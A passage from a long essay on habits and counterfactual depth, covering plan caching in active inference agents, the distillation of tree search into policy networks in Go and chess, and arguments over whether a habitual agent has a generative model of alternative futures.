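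The devaluation simulation allowed habits to form and kept the food in one place for 64 trials. The probability of option zero rose until the agent used it routinely, and processing time fell. At trial 48, the simulation changed the agent's preferences so that a neutral outcome became the preferred one. The agent went on as before, and each repetition strengthened the habit. A second run made the same change after only 16 trials. The agent altered its behaviour at once, before experiencing the devalued outcome, and went on to form a habit that suited its new preferences. In Adams's experiments, rats trained for a short time differed from rats trained for a long time in the same way.

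The match with the rats is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems, because Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, which has separate model-based and model-free systems, predicts the same pattern. Friston and colleagues also concede that active inference probably makes no behavioural predictions of its own, since by the complete class theorem any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. Their simulations show that an agent could acquire habits through this mechanism. In the two-system account, the two systems learn side by side, whereas in active inference an agent learns a habit only by first behaving in a goal-directed way, so every habit is a compiled policy.

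It is less clear how many alternatives the agent evaluates once the habit controls its behaviour. In the equations, the agent scores every plan and option zero wins by being the most probable, so the agent would still evaluate all ten plans on every trial. But the processing time fell, so the program may have been doing less work. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, describe one way this could happen. If the habit is sufficiently more probable than the other options before the agent looks ahead, the agent can drop those options from consideration. Statisticians call this cut-off Ockham's window. A strict cut-off leaves one option and a loose one leaves them all, so the same equations are compatible with almost any counterfactual depth.

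### Caching the probabilities of plans

In Maisto and colleagues' account, a plan's quality from a given state stays the same across trials as long as the environment works the same way and the agent wants the same things. Only the agent's belief about which state it is in changes. An agent that stores the probability of each plan in each state can therefore reuse the result of its planning.

The simulated rat runs through a maze that branches twice and has ten locations. Four of them can hold a reward, and one of four hidden contexts, A to D, determines which. The reward appears in the location the context indicates 95% of the time. The rat has 17 plans, four of which can lead to a reward, and makes four choices in each trial. The context is A for the first 20 of 40 trials, then changes to D without warning. The published results are averages over 100 runs.

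Without a cache, the agent goes through five stages at each choice. In stage A it estimates its present state. In stage B it predicts the possible next states, one step ahead. In stage C it scores each plan by following it to its end, and in stage D it turns the scores into probabilities and picks an action. It then acts, in stage E, and starts again. Whenever it completes the calculation it updates the cache:

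$$P(\pi\mid s)\leftarrow P(\pi\mid s)+w_s\big(\hat\pi-P(\pi\mid s)\big)$$

P(π|s) is the stored probability of a plan in state s, π̂ is the newly computed one, and w increases with the agent's confidence that it is in that state. Each combination of location and context counts as a separate state, so the agent can learn a route for context D without completely erasing the one for context A.

The three schemes use the same cache at different stages. In each, the agent takes a stored plan if its expected probability is above 0.9, and otherwise plans as usual.

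| Scheme | When the agent consults the cache | What it can skip | What it still looks ahead at | Mean time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start of a trial, using the last context it experienced | Checking the present context, predicting, scoring and selecting | Nothing | 0.0054 s |
| 2 | While predicting the next states (stage B) | Scoring the plans | Its possible next positions | 0.006 s |
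| 3 | While scoring the plans (stage C) | The rest of the scoring, once it meets a reliable entry | Paths as far as that entry | 0.0083 s |

The more an agent looks ahead, the longer it takes. An agent using the third scheme takes about 50% longer than one using the first. The mean times can be used to rank the schemes but not to work out the total time saved by caching, because they include trials on which the agent planned in full, and Maisto and colleagues report no mean time for an agent without a cache. With only 17 plans, caching cannot save much time.

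Under the first scheme, the cache usually takes over around trial 5. From then on, the agent selects its route without predicting where any route leads, so its counterfactual depth at decision time falls from 17 plans to none. It still compares the plans' stored probabilities, but these contain no description of an outcome.

The second scheme reduces depth gradually within a trial. The last of the four choices becomes habitual first, from about the fifth trial. Earlier choices follow, except the first, which never becomes habitual. The agent can therefore begin a trial by planning and finish it by habit.

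The running example suggests why late choices are easier to cache. With a factor of 1, the best plan at the start has a probability of 69.6%, which is below the threshold. At the left-hand junction only A and B remain, and turning right to reach B has a probability of about 95%. An agent that stored both figures would still compare four futures at the start but none at the junction. With a factor of 5, the best plan's probability exceeds 99% at the start, so the agent could store the whole route.

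Under the third scheme, habits appear equally often at all four choices, because the agent can simulate a plan up to a later state where the cache is reliable. Depending on how soon it reaches such a state, it may evaluate only part of one plan or all 17 in full.

Stopping early can make an agent miss a better reward. Suppose the cache at each junction compares only the moves still available there. Behind the right-hand door, turning left then has a probability of about 95%, because C is worth three more than D. An agent that explored the right-hand side first would find this entry, stop and settle for C's 4 without discovering that B was worth 5. Maisto and colleagues warn that agents using the second and third schemes can get stuck in this way, for example by choosing a small reward nearby over a larger one further off.

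### What brings planning back

After the context changes, all three agents perseverate, mostly continuing along the old route in trials 21 to 24, partly because a missing reward could be bad luck. As missing rewards accumulate, the agents become unsure which context they are in, the probability of the stored plan falls below 0.9, and they plan again. Under the first scheme, a route for context D replaces the old one at around trial 30.

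The agent can return to planning because it keeps estimating which context it is in. It can be uncertain among four contexts while it runs a cached route, but this gives it no more counterfactual depth than uncertainty about storms gives the tide forecaster. The agent can use the uncertainty to detect when its cached route may be wrong.

The first scheme is the most vulnerable to a change in context, because its agent uses the scores cached for the last context it experienced. Maisto and colleagues compare this agent to a person who tries to use a coffee machine after just hearing that it is broken. Agents using the other two schemes estimate the present context before they choose, so a cue about the change can influence their choice. But they also rely on old scores, and they can choose badly if conditions change faster than the cache is updated.

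Caching also requires the agent to know how its actions change its state, to have fixed preferences, to visit each state only once and to have a suitable plan in its repertoire. Because preferences are fixed, these simulations do not test devaluation. In the running example, with a factor of 5, an agent using the first scheme would keep choosing "left, right" after B had become worthless. The cached probability, like a model-free learner's stored value, already includes B's worth, whereas the successor agent stores worth separately.

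Maisto and colleagues suggest why overtrained rats might not return to planning. An animal that has lived for a long time in an unchanging environment may come to regard change as so unlikely that it stops looking for signs of it, and then nothing prompts it to plan again. They present this as speculation and note that experiments would have to separate choosing a plan from monitoring context. If they are right, two animals could store the same habit and differ only in how easily they return to planning. That difference is one possible reason to attribute counterfactual depth to an agent that is not using it.

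### Levels that lose their influence

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, trace habits to the balance between levels of one hierarchical model. The lower levels deal with immediate sensations and movements. In this framework, movement begins as a prediction of how the body will feel, and reflexes make the prediction come true. The higher levels cover longer periods and represent counterfactual future states, such as the meal that would follow from choosing one restaurant or another. They influence behaviour by setting the context for the levels below.

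One level's influence on another depends on precision, the confidence the system places in its signals. An animal that has pressed a lever for food many times develops very precise predictions at the lower level. Seeing the lever triggers a prediction of how pressing feels, and reflexes produce the movement. When the food loses its appeal, the higher levels may register the change, but they can no longer reduce the precision of the levels below, so the animal still presses the lever.

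The running example then has two possible depths. If the higher level still compares A, B, C and D while the lower level runs "left, right", the agent evaluates four futures and none of them affects what it does. This resembles the agent with a habit prior, which also scores every outcome correctly and acts against the scores. But Pezzulo and colleagues also liken habit formation to removing redundant parameters from a statistical model. If cues always lead to the right action, top-down control adds complexity without improving predictions, and an agent that minimises free energy does better without it. An agent that has removed this control might no longer compare the four futures at all.

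In this account, control can return from habit to planning during an action. Someone who turns left at a crossroads out of habit, to get to the office, may remember a moment later that they are going somewhere else today. The mistake produces a prediction error, and attention raises the precision of the higher levels so that they can correct the movement. The number of futures the agent considers would then rise from none to several within a single action.

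Pezzulo and colleagues describe the top of the hierarchy as "abstract, prospective and conscious reasoning", with unconscious processing further down. On this description, a habit counts as unconscious because it relies on the lower levels. They include this link between consciousness and the higher levels in their account without arguing for it separately, so it cannot be used to establish whether a habit agent is conscious. The link does, however, make it important to distinguish silencing the higher levels from removing them.

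### Habits that guide a search

So far, each agent has chosen from a list of plans. A robot with continuous movements has no such list, because it can move an arm or cross a room in infinitely many ways. It can use a habit to choose which plans to consider.

Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, on a limited set of movement sequences. The network learned a prior over its hidden variables at each step, which gave some sequences a much higher probability than others. To plan, the agent searched for hidden variables that would lead to a given goal, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. Matsumoto and Tani compared this agent with one that used a forward model, which predicts the result of any motor command but can be badly wrong about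 commands its training did not cover. In simulated robot tasks, the agent with the learned prior planned better because it confined its search to movements like those it had practised.

This kind of habit removes alternatives before the agent compares them. If an agent in the running example had only ever gone to B and C, it would tend to search those two and neglect A and D. It would still be planning, and would probably respond if B lost its value. But its depth would be closer to two than to four, and it might never find out that D had improved.

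Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, bring habit and planning still closer together by treating them as two estimates of a single variable, which they call the agent's intention. The habitual intention is the prior, which the agent computes in one pass from what it sees. The goal-directed intention is the posterior, which the agent finds by searching for an intention whose predicted consequences match an image of the goal. The search minimises free energy, and here the complexity term penalises distance from the prior, which keeps the agent's plans close to its habits. One network turns either intention into movement, so the planner can use skills learned through habit.

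The agent acts on a weighted average of the two:

$$z^{s}=\frac{w^{p}z^{p}+w^{q}z^{q}}{w^{p}+w^{q}},\qquad w=\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}$$

Here p marks the prior, q the posterior and s the combination, and σ is the standard deviation of each estimate. If the habit has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the plan one of 0.3, their weights are 100 and about 11, so the habit gets 90% of the weight in the intention. The combination is always more precise than either estimate. The agent stops searching once the combined estimate is precise enough, so a very precise habit can end the search after one iteration.

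Han and colleagues tested the model in a simulated maze, where an agent with a camera had to escape through one of two exits. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 at first and nothing later, when the right exit gave 500. Over 50 runs, the weight on the habit grew with training and the number of search iterations fell. To imitate devaluation, they switched the goal image from the left exit to the right one and watched the next two trials. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training changed direction significantly. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the change was less obvious. Some agents set off towards the left exit and then turned round.

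When the agents kept learning after the change, those with longer training took longer to adapt, but the habit was only part of the cause. These agents became more uncertain about their habits after the change and relied more on planning. The planning system was itself slow to adjust, perhaps because the penalty had kept it so close to the habit. This result does not fit well with the more usual explanation, that an old habit holds back a flexible planner.

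Even the best-trained agent in this model runs one iteration of the search, whereas an agent using the first caching scheme can run none. But the search covers fewer kinds of alternative than the planner's search in the running example. The agent first picks a goal by sampling a remembered view from the places with the highest reward, then looks for ways to reach that one goal. It doesn't compare the left exit with the right exit as it acts, so extra iterations make the plan more accurate without adding outcomes to compare.

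*Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) describes an earlier version, in which a robot searched a maze for a reward in one of two corners. The robot could not see the reward from a distance, and its habit was to visit one corner and then, if necessary, the other. When given an image of the goal, it planned a direct route by imagining eight steps ahead and repeatedly adjusting that sequence until it ended at the goal.

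This agent has considerable temporal depth, but its counterfactual depth is hard to state. Each adjustment produces a slightly different future that depends on the robot's own actions. Counting every version gives a depth equal to the number of adjustments, while counting only distinct outcomes gives a depth of one. The two counts can agree for an agent with a list of plans, as they do for the planner with four plans and four outcomes. For an agent that gradually improves a single plan, counterfactual depth depends on how different two futures must be to count as alternatives.

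## How search is distilled into a policy network

Maisto and colleagues' simulated rat had only 17 plans, so it could store a probability for each of them in every state. No program can do this for chess or Go, because a new game soon reaches a position that has never occurred. A compiled policy for these games has to be a function that also gives good moves in new positions. Researchers obtain such functions by distillation, training one system to reproduce the outputs of another, in this case a search procedure that compares possible continuations before each move.

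### Search as the teacher

Two groups independently developed a design in which a network and a search improve each other. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration. A slow tree search, the expert, finds good moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to predict them. The improved network then guides the next search. The paper applied this method to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone.

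AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position s and outputs a probability p for every move and a value v. The value estimates how likely the player to move is to win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are meaningless. The program then plays against itself and searches before each move by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves through a tree of positions that earlier simulations have explored. At each one it takes the move a with the highest total of

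$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have taken it, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that steers the search towards moves with a high P and shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with one pass of the network, and updates Q for every move that led to it. Each simulation is a rollout, although Go programmers use that word only for simulations that continue to the end of the game, which AlphaGo Zero's do not.

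The program converts the visit counts at the current position into probabilities, which Silver and colleagues write as π. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks each move in proportion to its count, and after that it plays the most visited one. When the game ends, every position in it receives a result z, which is 1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss

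$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search. The third discourages large parameters, so that the network does not fit its training games too closely.

In each round the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. A newly trained version replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games between them, played with search. The network keeps improving because the search usually picks much better moves than the network would alone, which gives it better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

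### From visit counts to a training target

Suppose the same procedure is applied to the running example. The program divides each worth by 5, so B counts as 1, C as 0.8, A as 0.4 and D as 0.2. Its untrained network gives left and right 50% each, and c is 1. For simplicity, every simulation finds the better outcome on the side it explores, and a side that no simulation has tried has a Q of 0. If the first simulation goes left, so do the next five. The seventh goes right, because the bonus for that side has grown large enough. After 100 simulations, 81 have gone left and 19 right.

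The training target for the start is therefore 0.81 for left and 0.19 for right. When the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the second term of the loss is 0.69. Training moves these probabilities to 0.81 and 0.19, which lowers the term to 0.49, its minimum for this target. The program also reaches B, so training moves the network's value for the start towards 1.

The 19% is the share of the search spent checking an option that turned out slightly worse, not the probability that going right is better. The network learns only from the result of the search, not from the tree, so its target doesn't include the fact that left leads to B and right leads to C. Another pair of outcomes with the same difference in value would have given much the same numbers.

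In Go, one search can add as many as 1,600 positions to the tree, while the training target has 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move and note that a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarise the resulting plan, which lets many computers share the work over a slow connection.

Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, while another learned to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. The two networks were almost equally good at predicting the chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, a measure of playing strength. The researchers' explanation is that training on visit shares penalizes a mistake between two nearly equal moves less than a mistake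 that loses the game.

The network's probabilities work somewhat like the habit prior in an active inference agent, since both favour what the agent has chosen before. But a search can correct the network's probabilities. Suppose B's worth falls to 0 after the network has learned to go left with probability 81% and right with probability 19%. The network on its own still goes left, then right, and gets nothing. When a search uses the same network, the first 11 simulations go left and the twelfth goes right. After 100 simulations, 19 have gone left and 81 right, so the program goes right and collects C. The next training target favours going right. The active inference agent with a strong habit prior, by contrast, kept repeating its old route.

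The correction is easy here because every simulation reaches an actual outcome. In Go, most simulations stop at an unfinished position that the network has to evaluate. If the value of winning changed, the network's outdated estimates would cause errors in the search.

### Switching the search off

Silver and colleagues also tested how well the network played without search. After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, they entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with 5 seconds per move, along with a player that always took the network's most probable move. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of games. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, a rate too low to check by playing matches.

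The network alone was still a strong player. Its Elo rating was 89 points below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. At that gap, the network would win about three in eight games between them.

Anthony and colleagues found no such loss at first. Their network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to copy, which is indistinguishable from an even match. But that search did not use a network. When they let the network guide the search, the new version won 97% of its games against the old one, which put the network behind. Later in training, networks comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. A compiled policy can therefore outplay a search with large counterfactual depth and still lose badly to a search that uses the policy itself.

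Chess programs show the same gap. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared several of them in one tournament, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design. Each has a policy output, which gives move probabilities, and a value output, which evaluates positions. The player using only the value output evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the highest-rated one.

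| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, and the chess programs used only 400 simulations per move, so the sizes of the gaps are not comparable across games. Comparing the positions one move ahead (the middle column) gains AlphaZero 215 points over its policy and Leela 126, and a full search gains each of them more than another 400. The policy and value outputs differ in other ways, so looking one move ahead may not account for all of the first gain.

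### Chess from a single look at each move

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network designed to play chess without search could do. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program evaluates each legal move once, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one it rates highest.

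The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on Lichess and solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles it was tested on. At most 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Its tournament rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations. At that difference, Stockfish would score about 91% of the points.

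Larger models played better but still fell short of their teacher. The tournament rating rose from 2,025 with 9 million parameters to 2,259 with 136 million and 2,299 with 270 million. If each further doubling in size added another 40 points, the model would need about ten more doublings to match its teacher, making it roughly a thousand times larger. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would be enough.

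They also trained smaller models on different targets, including one that predicted the value of a position and another that predicted only Stockfish's chosen move. With the same number of training examples, the models that predicted values were about 250 to 265 points stronger than the one that predicted moves. Their main explanation is that a single chosen move leaves out most of the engine's analysis. This agrees with the Hex result, where a network did better when its target included more than the search's final choice.

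Some of the large model's failures also come from what the training data left out. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves it will take, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all forced mates as a 100% chance of winning, so the training did not favor quick wins over slow ones. In one game, the smallest model could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. Since the network does not remember its previous choice, it can switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake, and then draw or even lose. To prevent this, the program consulted Stockfish when its five best moves all scored above 99%, and played the one Stockfish preferred, so its Lichess ratings include some help from a search engine in positions it had almost won. The network also receives only the present position, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the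 third time, which counts as a draw.

On Lichess, the model did much worse against other programs, with a rating of 2,299, than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions, so the model doesn't have to finish those games, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to programs, the model lost because of a single blunder. In one game it captured with a rook, evaluating the move as good for Black, while Stockfish's evaluation favoured White. One move later, the model's evaluation also favoured White. Searching even one move ahead with the same network would probably have caught the error.

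*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, reports chess-specific transformers that Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge are stronger than their own at a similar size. One of the Leela models found the only drawing move in a position where the defender had to build a fortress, a formation the attacker can't break. Programs that search remain stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search, from an April 2026 computer chess list. For chess without search it still cites the 2,895 from Lichess, which comes from a different pool of players, so the difference between the ratings doesn't measure the gap in strength.

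### Paying in training or at each move

If a network improves with training, it should need less search to play at a given level. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 Hex-playing networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at different stages, and varied the size of the search they used in play from 1 to 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, using ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed to play at the same level by a factor of about fifteen. This held down to a search of a single position, where the network plays almost unaided.

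At that rate, an agent that uses a 512-position search could play equally well searching about 34 positions after ten times the training, or two or three after a hundred times. About 200 times the training would remove the need for search. Training happens once and search happens at every move, so whether extra training saves compute overall depends on how many moves the agent will play. Suppose the original training used as much compute as a million 512-position searches. Ten times the training would then save compute overall after about 9.6 million moves.

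Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, because search has to improve the move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across every position it might face. He later saw this difference as the reason computation in one can substitute for computation in the other.

The rate may not hold in larger games. Hex on a 9×9 board is small, and Jones's best agents played it about perfectly after less than three hours of training on one graphics processor. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. These results support the idea that strength rises predictably with training, but they do not show that training replaces search at the same rate in a game like chess. The 270-million-parameter chess model was trained on the output of 8,864 days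 of engine time and still did not match its teacher.

### Reasoning compiled into direct answers

Language models can be distilled in the same way. A model that writes out intermediate text before it answers is often more accurate but slower, so researchers collect its final answers, discard the intermediate text and train the model to give those answers immediately. With Llama 2 70B Chat, a language model Meta released in 2023, the results depended on the task. On puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the model was right 56.1% of the time when answering directly, 77.2% when it first rephrased the question, and 75.7% when it answered directly after distillation. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the distilled model reached 98.0%, compared with 44.5% for the method it learned from, partly because its training kept only answers on which repeated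 attempts agreed. On mathematical word problems, where the method was to work through the steps in writing, distillation gave poor results. Later work has found a similar division. *System1-Arena* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ziabari and colleagues that models tuned for fast responses do better on commonsense tasks, while models tuned for slower reasoning do better on arithmetic and symbolic ones.

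### What the network keeps

Distillation best preserves a search's choices in situations like those in training. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest model on Fischer random chess, which keeps the rules of movement but shuffles the back row at the start. Its rating against programs fell 515 points, from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539. That is a large loss for a change that a search engine could handle by starting its simulations from the new position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a newer model on Stockfish 17 and found that it had some ability to combine what it had learned in unfamiliar positions.

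The alternatives that the search considered mostly disappear from the network's output. AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for each move but doesn't show what the opponent might reply. The chess transformer comes closer to comparing futures because it scores every legal move, but each score is only an estimated chance of winning. These outputs don't rule out look-ahead inside the network, and Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer's successive layers might carry out some steps of a search.

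A network alone also cannot search further when a position is difficult. Leela's policy takes about 4 milliseconds to produce a move, and giving it ten seconds would not change the answer, whereas a program with search could use the time to examine more continuations. The network may also lack the rules of the game. When Ruoss and colleagues let their move-scoring model choose among all moves that the notation can express, its choice was legal in only 0.5% of test positions, because training had never included an illegal move. During play, a separate program supplies the list of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero likewise gets the rules from outside its network and uses them to work out which position follows each move. A network needs both the rules and a search program to guide a new search.

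## Depth as a property of the model an agent has

If counterfactual depth is a property of the model an agent has, the habit agent has depth as long as its generative model covers several futures, each following from an action it could take, even if it no longer consults that model. The agent may still have the model it planned with, just as someone who drives the same way to work every day may still know the other roads.

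Friston's wording often supports this reading. He writes of systems that "have evolved thick generative models", and of what follows "if we entail generative models with temporal depth". Both phrases describe the model a system has, regardless of how the system is using it at the time.

But Friston also suggests that a person's model thickens and thins with the cycle of sleeping and waking, and that people lose consciousness when their models become as thin as a virus's. A person in dreamless sleep hasn't forgotten how the roads connect, since they still know it when they wake. The model that thins at night must therefore be one that is in use, and anyone who takes depth to be a matter of having a model must either reject Friston's suggestion or accept that dreamless sleepers have depth. They can accept this if depth is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, but then a lack of depth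 cannot explain why the sleeper is unconscious.

### Encoded models and descriptions from outside

It is not obvious what it means to have a generative model. Programs that simulate active inference store the model as tables of probabilities that we can inspect, but animals have no such tables.

Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Friston argued in 2020 that many writers confuse two probability distributions, the recognition density and the generative model. The recognition density is the agent's current belief about the hidden states of the world, which its internal states encode. On their view, the generative model is expressed in how the agent's beliefs and actions change, rather than held as an inner picture. For the listener who hears tapping at night, some state of the brain encodes "probably rain", while the model that connects rain with tapping lies in how the sound changes that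 state.

This gives "entail", the word Friston often uses, a fairly definite meaning. A system entails a model if it changes as though it were carrying out inference under that model. But an observer may be able to use a model to predict a system that carries out no inference. An astronomer predicts a planet's path by solving equations that the planet itself does not solve. In the same way, a model of four futures might predict what the habit agent does without the agent carrying out inference under that model.

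### How the habit agent gets a deep model for free

There is a four-premise argument that every agent has counterfactual depth on this reading, which would make the criterion trivial.

1. An observer can describe any system that keeps returning to a limited set of states as lowering surprise under some model.
2. For any behaviour, there are beliefs and preferences under which that behaviour is the best choice.
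3. Those beliefs and preferences can belong to a model that branches over the agent's possible actions.
4. A system has a model if the model describes it in this way.

It follows that the habit agent has counterfactual depth, and so does a reflex.

Friston accepts the first premise and applies it even to a drop of oil in water. The drop keeps its shape, so someone can measure its diameter repeatedly, whereas a drop of ink disperses and leaves nothing to measure. On his account, any process with lasting measurable characteristics, including the oil drop, must increase the evidence for its own model. He does not count viruses and oil drops as conscious because he requires a conscious system to have a model of the future. But this requirement can't exclude them if an observer can attribute such a model to them at will.

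The second premise comes from the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for someone with some prior belief, or a limit of such rules. Suppose B is worth either 5 or 0 and the habit agent cannot find out which. Going left then right earns 5 if B is worth 5 and 0 otherwise, while going right then left earns 4 either way. Neither rule is better in both cases, and "left, right" is the better choice for anyone who is more than 80% sure that B is worth 5. The habit agent therefore behaves like a planner with that much confidence in B.

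If the agent could see what B is worth, the theorem would not apply to its habit. An agent that went to B when B was worth 5 and to C otherwise would earn 5 or 4, which is never worse than the habit and sometimes better, so the habit would be inadmissible. Active inference can still count the habit as optimal because it treats preferences as prior beliefs too, so an observer can attribute to the agent a preference for B that is unrelated to B's worth. This is how Friston and colleagues could claim that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors, but calling a behaviour "optimal" then no longer rules anything out.

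The third premise is easy to check, since several models fit an agent that always goes left and then right.

| Model an observer could attribute | Best plan | Futures covered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D are still worth 2, 5, 4 and 1 | left, right | 4 |
| B is worth 1 and the others nothing | left, right | 4 |
| The right-hand door is locked, A is worth 2 and B is worth 5 | left, right | 2 |
| The only thing the agent can do is go left, then right | left, right | 1 |

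The habit agent's behaviour is the same under all of these models, so the redescription lets the observer assign it whatever depth they prefer, not specifically four.

Other well-known results have the same weakness. Representation theorems such as Leonard Savage's show that an agent whose choices obey certain rules of rationality acts as if it had beliefs about the world and valued its outcomes. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that one may be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts at random. In the running example, an agent that tosses a coin at each junction is choosing optimally if all four outcomes are worth the same. They make a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. On their reading,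 it shows only that the best controller has a deterministic policy, and that policy could take the same action in every state. The habit agent's two stored moves would count as a model in this trivial sense.

### Requiring the model to be physically real

The fourth premise is the one to give up. If an observer can merely use a model to describe a system, the model reflects the observer's choice of description. To conclude more about the system, we have to require that something in it corresponds to the model.

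Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, give a way to state the requirement by separating the probability of a neural state from the probability that the state encodes. For example, if a nerve cell fires faster the more likely rain is, the probability that the cell is firing fast at a given moment is different from the probability of rain that its firing encodes. In their view, a description of how neural states change over time, however exact, cannot explain consciousness computationally unless it also specifies what computation those changes carry out.

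An observer can assign a probability close to 1 that the habit agent will go left, but that probability describes the agent's own behaviour. Nothing in the agent encodes the probability of reaching C by going right and then left, so under this requirement it does not automatically count as having the planner's model. It does carry some information about the world, because it distinguishes the start from the left-hand junction, but this information concerns where it is now. A habit agent that had kept the planner's tables would still meet the requirement, even if it never used them, because the tables encode all four paths.

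Wiese and Friston add that a system may carry out the computations associated with consciousness and still only simulate a conscious system. In 2024, Wiese developed this into a condition on causal flow, the pattern in which a system's parts influence one another. In a conventional computer, memory is separate from the processor, so one stored value affects another only through the processor. In a brain, the corresponding parts act on one another directly. Wiese argued that this difference can distinguish systems that replicate consciousness from those that only simulate it.

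Whatever its merits, that condition cannot settle whether the habit agent has counterfactual depth. The planner and the habit agent both fail it if they run on the same laptop, even though the planner compares four futures, and both might pass if they were built from nerve cells. Causal flow bears on whether a system really carries out inference, but it does not determine how many futures that inference covers.

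### Getting a model out of a policy

Another reply to the triviality problem requires that an observer can recover the model from the agent and that the model accurately describes the agent's surroundings. The observer then cannot choose the model. Richens and colleagues proved that such a model can be recovered from any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it reaches state s′ with probability P, which depends only on s, a and s′. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, and it always sees which state it is in. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

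The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a function that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A simple goal names a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or at some point in the future. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so it measures the length of the task rather than counterfactual depth. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where the failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent. It assumes nothing else about the agent, including how it learned or how it works inside.

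Suppose we change the running example so that a gust of wind sometimes blows the agent off course at the start, and going left takes it through the left-hand door only 70% of the time. Suppose also that it can walk back and try again after each trip. An outsider who doesn't know the 70% can find it by offering the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can go left first and then get through the left-hand door at most k times in ten attempts, or go right first and then do so more than k times in ten. The agent's first move shows which option it is pursuing.

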